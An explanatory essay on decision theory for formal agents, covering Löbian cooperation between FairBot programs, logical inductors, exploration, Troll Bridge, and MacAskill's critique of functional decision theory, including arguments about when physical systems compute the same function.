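The theorem that costs this agent $5 also lets programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, concerns a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program and the programs can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

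Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. This implication is provable in arithmetic from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats this derivation and also considers whether either player could gain by submitting a different program. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot cannot prove that the program cooperates, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. FairBot then defects too, so the player gains nothing by switching.

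FairBot as described can search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. These programs still find the proofs they need and cooperate if the limit is large enough. The result also covers two different programs, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

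This result goes beyond the case of identical twins, because proof can establish that two programs' choices match even when the programs have different code and no common history. But FairBot never compares the outcomes of cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets $1,000,000, although defecting would get it $1,001,000. The result is good evidence that an agent can discover logical links by proof, but it doesn't show how to use them to choose the best option. As in the five-and-ten problem, finding a proof makes its conclusion true, and FairBot does well because its designer chose a conclusion that leads to a good outcome.

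### Prices for unproved mathematics

An agent often has to act before it can prove anything. It could instead assign probabilities to mathematical statements, as the person with two distant calculators did when she gave each possible product a 50% chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own code would already be certain of its output.

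*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The paper motivates the algorithm with a stock market, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains more briefly. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "678 × 987 = 669,186" costs 50 cents today, the statement has a probability of 50%. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on what it can lose could make unlimited profits by trading in it.

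Shares in a statement that can't be proved or disproved might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market values shares by considering every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with basic logic and what has been proved so far. Shares in such a statement can then keep a price above zero, and the prices of a statement and its negation still add up to $1.

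This gives an agent a record of correlations, much like the diary of rain and wet roads. Suppose two programs always return the same output on a long series of inputs, but no one has proved that they always will. A trader who bet on their agreement would keep making money until the prices reflected the pattern. So a logical inductor can learn that a twin's outputs match the agent's long before it can prove anything about the twin's code.

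The agent could then evaluate each option by conditioning on the statement that it returns that option. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that some supporters hope for such an evidential version of FDT, but they had no definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical statements. As in EDT, conditioning on an option that the agent is certain it won't return means dividing by zero.

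If the agent is only nearly certain to take the $5, dividing by the probability of taking the $10 works, but the result can be absurd. Suppose the market assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the agent taking the $10 bill, and nine-tenths of that probability is on cases where the bill is worthless. Taking the $10 then has a conditional value of 0.1 × $10 = $1. The agent therefore takes the $5, which keeps the probability of taking the $10 very low.

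*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why traders may be unable to make money by correcting this. In its example, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It bets correctly on what taking $5 will pay, and it also bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes $10. The second bet is void unless the agent takes $10, which never happens, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets in every round. A logical inductor can therefore keep the agent taking $5 forever.

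A commenter replied that logical inductors would handle this case if they assigned probability 1 to everything already proved, since it is easy to prove what the $10 bill pays. But an agent needs a logical inductor mainly when it can't find a proof, and the problem remains in those cases.

### Learning by forced exploration

An agent can get evidence about an option only by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every option with some small probability, epsilon. It must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

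This works in a long series of five-and-ten problems. The misleading trader loses money whenever the agent happens to take $10, and the agent ends up taking $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. The drawback is that the agent also sometimes takes disastrous actions.

A more serious failure occurs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent plays many rounds against a predictor who knows exactly as much as it does, and so can't foresee when it will explore. At first the agent usually takes one box, and the predictor fills box B. When the agent happens to explore by taking both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches. The predictor notices and begins to leave box B empty, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more, since the agent now gets nothing when it explores by taking one box. The agent goes on taking both boxes and gets $1,000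 in nearly every round.

Exploration separates the agent's act from whatever usually determines it, including the reasoning that the predictor is trying to forecast, just as hosing the road on random days separates its wetness from rain. The agent therefore learns what its act causes, but its experiments break the logical link it was supposed to learn about. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same result in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent who tries to imitate the agent, where both learn to defect.

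The link remains if the predictor can also foresee the agent's exploration. The predictor then fills box B when the agent is about to explore by taking one box and leaves it empty when the agent is about to take both, so the agent learns to take one box. The predictor must therefore be able to predict the agent's random choices for the agent to discover that the forecast depends on it, but this ability makes no difference in Fiona's graph.

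Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare, unpredictable experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not hold it against the agent. The experiment may then show that stealing is profitable, but an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

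Logical inductors also have trouble with the version of FDT that chooses a whole policy. In the second case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while a very powerful predictor thinks each is equally likely. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 on seeing a 0. If that reward is $100, the policy "$5 on 0, $10 on 1" pays $5 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average of $57.50, while always taking $10 pays only $10.

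The logical inductor agent learns to always take $10. When it sees a 0, no reward is available, and when it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0. Fiona would avoid this by choosing her policy with the probabilities she had before seeing the bit. A logical inductor has no obvious earlier beliefs to go back to, because it keeps working out more mathematics and its older probabilities reflect mistakes as well as ignorance.

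### Troll Bridge

Both proof and conditioning can also produce a link that shouldn't be there. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the version based on pure logic, this happens only if arithmetic is inconsistent, so most people would cross.

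Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and follows the chicken rule. Let P be "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have proved either that crossing has a better result or that it wouldn't cross. Since it did cross, arithmetic is inconsistent in either case.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
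4. So if P is provable, P is true, and arithmetic can prove this from the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the agent stays put.

Starting with the best outcome doesn't help, because to prove that crossing yields 10, the agent would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. One might defend the agent on the grounds that it acts only on proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe.

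That defence doesn't work for an agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk. But suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it has proved, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without expecting to gain by it. If P is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only if a rule like the chicken rule forced it to, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. This again makes P true if it is provable, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster.

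*Troll Bridge* compares this with the smoking lesion problem. An inconsistency in the agent's logic would cause both the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An onlooker who knew the code and saw the agent cross could reasonably infer that something was wrong with its logic. The agent makes the same inference about an act it is only considering, so it behaves as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

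*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a case with the same structure to challenge Garrabrant's proposal to identify genuine logical consequences by the length of their proofs. It argues that the proof itself gives us reason to trust our intuition that the bad outcome isn't a real consequence of the act.

One way to avoid this problem is to stop deriving hypotheticals from proofs. In the terms of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the agent at the bridge has an "inferential" theory of counterfactuals. If it holds that Y would follow from X, and X turns out to be true, it must accept Y. A "subjective" theory drops this requirement, so Löb's theorem no longer gives the agent a reason to stay, and it can cross if it already expected crossing to go well. But its decision then depends on its prior expectations,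 which the search for proofs was meant to supply.

An FDT agent would also cross if its graph has no arrow from its output to the consistency of arithmetic and it thinks arithmetic is more than 50% likely to be consistent, since crossing then has a higher expected value than staying. In the smoking lesion problem, Fiona had a reason to leave out the arrow from her function's output to the lesion, because the output is a mathematical fact and the lesion is a physical condition. Here, the output and the consistency of arithmetic are both mathematical facts, so she would need another reason.

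Demski and Garrabrant observe that people rarely have this kind of trouble. Someone who knows she will take a $10 bill over a $5 one may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Even in that odd scenario, she sees that she would have only $5, so she takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think people must be doing something that nobody yet knows how to write down for a formal agent. A philosopher who describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from its environment and can ask how different agents would do in it. The agent has to find that boundary from the inside, in a world that contains its own code and in which it makes only one of its possible choices.

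## When two physical systems compute the same function

To find her decision function in the world, an agent has to know which physical systems compute it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which systems do.

1. FDT tells an agent to suppose changes in whatever depends on her decision function's output, so its advice depends on which physical systems compute that function.
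2. Which function a system computes depends on how someone reads its physical states as symbols.
3. No reading is the correct one.
4. So there is no fact about whether a predictor's simulation computes the agent's function, and FDT gives no definite advice in Newcomb's problem.

MacAskill supports the second and third premises with an example of two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. Given 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two calculators compute different functions. But if people in that country write "−" before positive numbers and nothing before negative ones, both calculators add and only the notation differs. He thinks there is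 no deeper fact about which description is right. A simulation is a physical process too, so whether the agent should take one box or two depends on how we interpret the simulation.

### Changing the labels

A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states match one for one, so nobody has to settle whether they run "the same" algorithm. The commenter imagines a simulation of the agent that answers in French. The agent can still compare a world where she returns *one-box* and it returns *une boîte* with a world where she returns *two-box* and it returns *deux boîtes*. She and the simulation differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't affect what is in the boxes.

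The reply works because the foreign calculator uses different symbols for different numbers. Let f(x) be the sum and r the recoding into those symbols, so that the foreign calculator shows r(f(x)). If f(x) were different, r(f(x)) would be different too, whatever anyone takes the symbols to mean. The foreign display therefore passes the "would be different" test on both readings, even though the two machines compute the same function on only one reading. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know which final state of the simulation leads the predictor to fill the box, which is an ordinary causal fact.

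But the recoding has to be the same for every sum. If we could choose a new one each time, we could get right answers from a broken calculator that always shows 0, by taking "0" to mean 7336 for one sum and 76 for the next. The reply doesn't specify which mappings between physical states and symbols are allowed.

MacAskill's second example relies on this gap. He says that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run very many algorithms at once, because many mappings fit it. Suppose one of these mappings matches a process in the US economy to FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes that FDT returns a different output must then suppose that the economy goes differently too. That difference could easily outweigh the million dollars in the box, although it clearly has nothing to do with her choice.

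Demski agrees that a successful account should not have this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. FDT's supporters can't exclude the economy merely because the match is accidental, since they want an agent to cooperate with an alien twin who shares no history with her. If the alien and the economy differ, they must differ in what each would have done in other circumstances.

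### Every computation in a rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the problem extends to every ordinary object. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs the proof. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. One example uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sitting in a field from 12:00 to 12:07.

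1. Light and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages. The rock's physical states in one stage are all different from its states in the others.
3. Let "A" stand for any state from stages 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "B" for any state from stages 2, 4 and 6.
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

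The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who wondered whether the microscopic activity in a pail of water might briefly match a human program.

These arguments rely on the simple mapping account, on which a system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states in the right order. On this account, the predictor's simulation runs the agent's reasoning, but so do the rock and the artery with the lesion. The account therefore gives FDT no basis for treating the prediction and the cancer differently.

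According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objects that someone has to choose the computation first and then fit the rock to it. So watching a rock, unlike running a simulation, couldn't tell a predictor what Fiona will choose, because the predictor would already need to know her choice to decide which of the rock's states to label *one-box*.

### What would have happened otherwise

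Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the automaton. A real implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. If the rock is in an A state, it must go to a B state however it came to be in A. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this requirement, because a passing cloud could have sent it to a different state. An implementation must also have states corresponding to parts of the automaton that this run never reached. Accounts that add such a requirement are called counterfactual or causal, depending on whether the requirement concerns what would have happened or what causes what.

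In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Bishop was arguing against the idea that a computer could have mental states, and a trace may be enough for that purpose. It isn't enough for FDT, because Fiona needs to know what the forecast would have been if she had decided differently, and she can't learn this from a match with the one sequence that occurred.

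Chalmers found that even the stronger requirement is too easy to meet. An object can meet it for every automaton that takes no inputs if it has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set. Inputs make this harder, because the object would also have to respond correctly if its inputs were different. But an object that gives the right outputs for any inputs can still meet the requirement if it has a dial and records every input, because the record can stand in for the automaton's internal state.

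Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several parts, each depending on the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect each other as the automaton's rules require, even for combinations of states that never occur. An object could still meet these requirements without truly implementing the automaton if every region recorded the complete history of all the others, but with three parts it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic object could meet the requirements this way, though he concedes that his definition wrongly admits such objects in principle.

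This is a good answer to MacAskill's third premise. An observer can choose which of a system's computations to describe, but whether the system performs a given complex computation is an objective matter. The economy would perform FDT's computation only if its parts responded to one another as the algorithm's parts do, under every variation. It would also have to take Fiona's beliefs and observations as its inputs, since FDT's output on other inputs is a different variable. An economy that met all these conditions by chance would be very much like the alien twin, and it would be less clear that Fiona should ignore it.

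### Machines with a job to do

The mechanistic account adds that a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose parts have the function, in the engineer's or biologist's sense, of processing something according to a rule. Rocks and economies don't qualify. *Does Computation Require Representation?* stresses that computation doesn't require meaning. This weakens MacAskill's calculator example, which assumes that we must know what "−" means to foreigners before we can say what their machine computes.

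The mechanistic account also explains how a system can miscompute. Suppose a cosmic ray makes a calculator show 3159 for 6288 + 1048. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a causal account, the machine has computed some other function, whereas on the mechanistic account it has made an error in addition. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on something like this when they say that "well-functioning" calculators must agree, and when they describe an imperfect predictor as having made an error.

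| Account | Does the predictor's simulation compute the agent's function? | Does a rock? | Does an economy that matches it by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes, but under other mappings it computes other functions | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual or causal | Yes, if it would also have matched her in other circumstances | No | Only if it would also have matched her in other circumstances |
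| Mechanistic | Yes, if it works properly | No | No |

Purpose may be the wrong test for FDT, though. If a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of Fiona, its parts would arguably have no purpose, since nobody designed them and they didn't evolve. But its choices would still match hers in every circumstance, and she would presumably want to cooperate with it. The mechanistic account also requires that what a computer processes could be made of different materials. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) argues that on one reading of this requirement too many things compute, while on the other brains may not compute at all. If brains don't compute, a human agent has no decision function for a predictor to share.

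Gualtiero Piccinini, who developed the mechanistic account, has since proposed a stricter mapping account with Neal Anderson. They require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it represents. A rock warming in the morning sun doesn't meet this requirement, because you can tell from its temperature how far through the sequence it is, but you can't tell that from the computational state "A" or "B" alone.

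### How much two programs must share

Even if the predictor's computer definitely runs some program, the agent still needs to know whether that program counts as hers. Chalmers describes two machines that compute the same function by very different algorithms. One returns 0 for every number, while the other works out whether the number is prime and then returns 0 either way.

FDT can't require two systems to run the same algorithm to count as computing the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) extends this to someone who predicts a calculator's answer. She and the calculator both depend on addition, even if she adds in a different way. If only a copy of the agent's algorithm counted, FDT would recommend two-boxing against any predictor who reached the agent's conclusion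 by a different method. Chalmers's test requires matching parts, so although it can show that a simulation has the agent's organisation, a differently built predictor might fail it and still compute the agent's function.

A test that only compares outputs would be too lax. A predictor might forecast one-boxing for everybody, whatever Fiona's function returns. If her function returns *one-box* in Newcomb's problem, it agrees with the predictor on the only input that matters here. If that made them the same function, she would suppose that the forecast changes with her output, and would give up $1,000 for nothing. The result of the test also depends on her decision. If her function returned *two-box*, it would disagree with the forecast, so there would be no link and two-boxing would be right. She needs to know whether there is a link before she decides, so she can't use this test.

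Requiring agreement on more inputs often helps. If the $1,000,000 were in the transparent box and the $1,000 were at stake in the other, Fiona would take both boxes, and the constant forecaster would be wrong about her. But a simpler agent who takes one box whatever the payoffs are computes the same function, on every input, as a sign with "one box" painted on it, and the sign would still read "one box" if she changed her mind.

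FDT's formula suggests a standard between these two. Fiona sets a variable named after a procedure, "what FDT returns on these inputs", rather than after the procedure's result. A forecast could count as depending on this variable if the predictor made it by working out what the procedure returns, using any method that gets the right answer. A predictor with her own way of reasoning would meet this standard, but the painted sign would not. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want this standard, but their definition mentions only the function. The standard would also need an explanation of what it takes for a physical process to work out the result of one procedure rather than another that happens to give the same answer.

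The two systems may also share much less than a whole mind. Soares (2022), in *Notes on Can you control the past*, says that the predictor doesn't contain the person who has felt the wind on her face, but it might contain the algorithm she uses to decide a simple problem. He compares two calculators, one checking whether 7 divides 1331 and the other checking whether 1331 is prime. If the second tries one divisor after another, it will also divide 1331 by 7, so the two share that step.

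This makes the predictor's task easier, but Fiona has to choose where to divide up her own reasoning. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata at different levels of detail, and the philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that existing theories allow one system to implement several complex automata at the same time. This is not a problem for the predictor's computer, since Fiona only has to ask whether her function is among the functions the computer computes. It is harder for Fiona to say which of the functions her own brain computes is the one she is choosing an output for.

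### Leaving it to the agent's beliefs

Demski's broader reply to MacAskill is that FDT may not need an objective fact about logical links. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem belong to the agent and aren't features of the world, and an agent could treat the logical links in her graph the same way. FDT's advice would then be definite given her model. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less, and an agent with a strange enough model could link her choice to the economy without making any mistake by her own standards.

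He also says he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are running in it. Anyone who shares this view of the mind has a reason to reject MacAskill's third premise. The argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the view, and Putnam used the rock to argue against it.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) is a formal attempt to derive which programs are running in a world from an agent's beliefs about it.

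1. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers two things together: what programs return, and what state the physical world is in. She hasn't worked out all of mathematics, so a hypothesis can allow a program more than one output.
2. An operation called the bridge transform finds the facts about programs that show up in the physical state. Roughly, a program's output shows up if the hypothesis would not allow the same physical state with a different output.
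3. The agent knows her own source code, so she can apply this test to it and find the inputs on which the world runs it.
4. To evaluate a policy, she considers the possibilities in which her code follows that policy wherever it runs.

Suppose her hypothesis is that box B is full if and only if her program returns *one-box*. A full box is then incompatible with *two-box*, so her output constrains the state of the box. If her hypothesis about the lesion allows cancer with either output, her output doesn't constrain whether she has cancer. The sum does constrain the foreign calculator's display, because a display of −7336 is incompatible with a sum of 7337 whatever the minus sign means. No program's output constrains the rock's states if she believes that the weather determines them regardless of what any program returns.

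The bridge transform can only find links that the hypothesis already contains. A contrived hypothesis could tie the rock's temperature to her program's output, so she needs initial beliefs that favour simple hypotheses, and what counts as simple depends on the language she describes them in. In the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and she judges a policy by the worst of them. This is more cautious than using ordinary expected utility, as FDT does.

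The theory also restricts what an agent can value. Other things being equal, she can't prefer a world in which fewer programs run, so she can't count running any program as bad in itself. That is hard to accept for someone who thinks, as Demski does, that suffering depends on which computations are running. The agent also has to know her own source code, and Kocurek doubts that most people know theirs.

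## Predictors and agents that only resemble the decision-maker

As the eye-colour example showed, a forecast can be accurate without depending on what an agent's function returns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most ways of forecasting people's choices are like this. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. She does better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem, but she isn't running the agent's function or anything like it. FDT therefore seems to treat her forecast as merely correlated with the agent's choice, like cancer in the smoking lesion problem, and to recommend taking both boxes.

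MacAskill credits Demski with suggesting that FDT should accept this, but replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation. The case for one-boxing, he argues, never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation or uses some other method.

To test that answer, suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, and 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box. The predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else, so she is right 90% of the time.

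| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average, but only because most of them are Scottish. An English player who takes one box gets nothing. One commenter pointed out that EDT might also recommend two-boxing here, because if the agent knows her nationality and how the predictor works, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B. FDT therefore loses little by two-boxing in this version.

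MacAskill's answer weakens one argument for FDT. FDT's supporters often point out that one-boxers get rich, but in his example they do and FDT still recommends two-boxing. Supporters have to say that these one-boxers are rich because of their nationality, not their choice. Causal theorists say much the same about one-boxers in the original problem.

In his comments on the essay, Demski distinguishes "evidential" Newcomb problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, from "functional" ones, where the prediction depends on her function. The transparent-box problem is functional but not evidential, so he expects some problems to be evidential but not functional, and he thinks FDT's supporters would take both boxes in those. But he also shares the intuition that FDT two-boxes more often than one would like. He treats this as a further requirement on a future account of logical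 links, and would start with strong predictors and then try to extend one-boxing to weaker ones.

He also argues that a forecast from nationality may depend slightly on the agent's function. Say she is a Scot who takes two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she supposes that her function returns *one-box*, she may have to suppose that the other readers take one box too. Whether this helps her depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box for any nation where most people take one box, raising the share of Scots who do so from 45% to 55% would fill it, but raising it from 30% to 40% would not.

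In another of MacAskill's examples, a predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick it up. This example fits two graphs. If the colour makes her grab the box whatever she concludes, the forecast doesn't depend on her function. But if the predictor has learned how the agent's reasoning responds to green, the forecast might have been different if her function had returned something else given a green box. To choose between the graphs, the agent needs to know how the predictor learned about her.

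### From a lesion to a predictor in small steps

MacAskill's next argument is that FDT draws a sharp line where the world has none.

1. A process like the lesion could cause people to take one box and also cause the million to be in box B. FDT then recommends taking both boxes.
2. If a full-blown predictor decides whether to put the million there, FDT recommends taking one box.
3. A long series of tiny physical changes could turn the process into the predictor.
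4. So at some point in the series, a tiny change reverses FDT's advice.
5. It is implausible that such a tiny change could affect what the agent ought to do.

In another version, the process stays the same, but a person looks at it, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the million in box B. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, and finds it arbitrary that the same influence should count differently because it passes through another person. He also asks what FDT would recommend if this person only partly understood what she was doing.

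One commenter replied that the process is still upstream of the agent's decision in this version. If the person just reads the process, she adds a causal step between it and the box, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes. FDT's advice changes only if her forecast depends on the output of the agent's function.

The series of small changes is harder to answer. Several commenters reject the fifth premise, because small changes often reverse good advice. If a traveller prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels and its price gradually rises, at some point a one-cent increase changes where she should stay. Demski adds that CDT has such reversals too. If a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in, a small change in the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends.

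In these examples, the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so choosing wrongly makes little difference. But if a forecast either depends on Fiona's function or doesn't, a tiny physical change could alter the value of one-boxing by nearly a million dollars. FDT's supporters can use the hotel reply only if the strength of the dependence changes gradually.

### Giving the link a strength

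A simple model illustrates how that could work. Suppose the prediction follows Fiona's function with probability *q* and is otherwise independent of it. When it is independent, let *b* be the probability that box B is full. Her options are worth

one-box: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *b* × $1,000,000

two-box: (1 − *q*) × *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing therefore gains *q* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, whatever *b* is. The advice changes at *q* = 0.001, the same threshold that *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives for an agent unsure whether a match exists. At 0.0011 one-boxing is $100 better and at 0.0009 it is $100 worse. The advice still reverses suddenly, but the value of each option changes smoothly, as in the hotel example.

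The low threshold also weakens MacAskill's claim that FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. If Fiona knows only that the predictor has a good record, she should take one box unless she is at least 99.9% sure that the forecast doesn't depend on her function's output. But the same arithmetic applies to the smoking lesion problem, where the stakes are also $1,000 and $1,000,000. She should refrain from smoking if she thinks there is much more than a 0.1% chance that the cancer somehow depends on her function's output.

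The strength *q* differs from the predictor's accuracy. The nationality predictor is right 90% of the time but has a *q* of 0, while a predictor who tracks Fiona's function with 1% noise has a *q* of 0.98. The model also assumes that *q* has a definite value for every process in MacAskill's series. A predictor that simulates the agent in some fraction of cases and otherwise goes by nationality easily meets this assumption, since the fraction can rise gradually. MacAskill's series instead makes a single process more and more like a reasoner, and FDT has no rule for whether *q* is one half when the process is halfway there or stays at 0 until the last part is in place. Interpreting *q* as the agent's own confidence makes it easier to vary smoothly, but the agent still needs an account of what she is confident about, which again requires saying when two systems compute the same function.

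*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests using randomised trials to test whether a claimed predictor relies on a superficial correlation. For example, researchers could persuade randomly chosen people to change how they decide before the predictor examines them, then count how many forecasts change to match. A predictor who relies on nationality would change none of her forecasts. This test would give *q* a practical meaning even for clumsy predictors. But such a trial measures what happens when people become different kinds of agents, so it would miss the logical link between twins with no shared history.

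The same post accepts that the advice can reverse more than once as predictors and agents become more capable. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that goes by nationality and one box against a predictor that simulates the agent. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation should take one box there and both in reality, which gets her $1,001,000. The post also says that two-boxing is usually right against a perceptive human who goes by gut feeling. This is hard to reconcile with its own formula, which favors two-boxing only if the human's feeling follows the agent's reasoning less than once in a thousand times.

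### Links to other decisions

An agent who can detect the simulation returns different outputs for the inputs "simulated" and "real". Schwarz asks how independently such outputs can vary. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem, can she still assume that it returns B′ in the second? If not, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

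Suppose Fiona can take $10 or $12 today, with no predictor involved, and will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If she evaluates taking the $12 by imagining that her function outputs "take the extra money" whenever that is possible, she will expect to two-box tomorrow and lose far more than $2. She would then take the $10, which is absurd. But holding all the function's other outputs fixed can also seem wrong. If its output were "refuse" when a rescuer asked for $1,000, it is hard to imagine its output being "pay" when another rescuer asked for $1,001 in otherwise identical circumstances.

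If Fiona sets her whole policy at once, she can choose "$12 today, one box tomorrow" without working out how one output affects the other. That answers Schwarz's question for her own choices, provided she knows which inputs each choice will have. It doesn't settle how much her policy determines another agent's choice, or a future choice of her own that something else partly controls.

In the gym example, suppose Fiona needs all 36 of the $1,000 visits to get the $1,000,000 benefit. On each of the 35 later occasions, she has a 95% chance of following today's output and otherwise stays at home. If her function returns *go*, she has about a 17% chance of completing all 36 visits, so her expected benefit is about $166,000 and her expected spending is $34,250. At 90% per visit, her chance of finishing falls to 2.5%. Her expected benefit is then about $25,000, less than her expected spending of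 $32,500, so she should skip the gym. A link of 0.1% is enough in Newcomb's problem, but 90% is too weak here because the benefit requires every later visit to go as planned.

### Links to other people

In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man has a child because his father may have followed FDT, which extends the link to another generation. On Schwarz's reading, supposing that FDT recommends an act means supposing that every FDT agent in history who faces that situation does it.

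How strong does the link to his father have to be? Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with a child is worth *m*, and never existing is worth 0. His father's choice follows the function they share with probability *q*, and otherwise his father has him anyway. His options are worth

have a child: *m*

stay childless: (1 − *q*) × 100.

He should have the child if *q* is greater than 1 − *m*/100. If *m* is 40, the link must be stronger than 60%, but if *m* is 90, a link above 10% is enough. Schwarz's man highly values existing even if he is miserable, so a fairly weak link could commit him to an unhappy life.

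Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. Whether he is right depends on whether changing the son's theory also changes his father's. If we compare two sons whose fathers both followed FDT, he is right. But if each father followed the same theory as his son, CDT fathers who faced this choice would have stayed childless, and their sons wouldn't exist. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, since the son already exists and can now avoid the misery. An FDT agent, however, lets his own existence vary in his hypotheticals, as he does with a blackmail letter he has already received.

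Similar people can also help each other. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions and don't regard voting as irrational. Suppose ten people share a decision function and support the same candidate, who is five votes behind without them. Voting costs each of them $10, and a win is worth $1,000 to each. Carl thinks his vote won't change the result, so he stays home. Fiona supposes that all ten vote if she does, so she expects to gain $990 by voting.

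Voting can be worthwhile for Fiona even if the other coalition members don't always follow her output. If each of the other nine has only a 50% chance of following it and otherwise stays at home, she still has an even chance of getting the five extra votes she needs. The expected value of voting is then $500 − $10 = $490.

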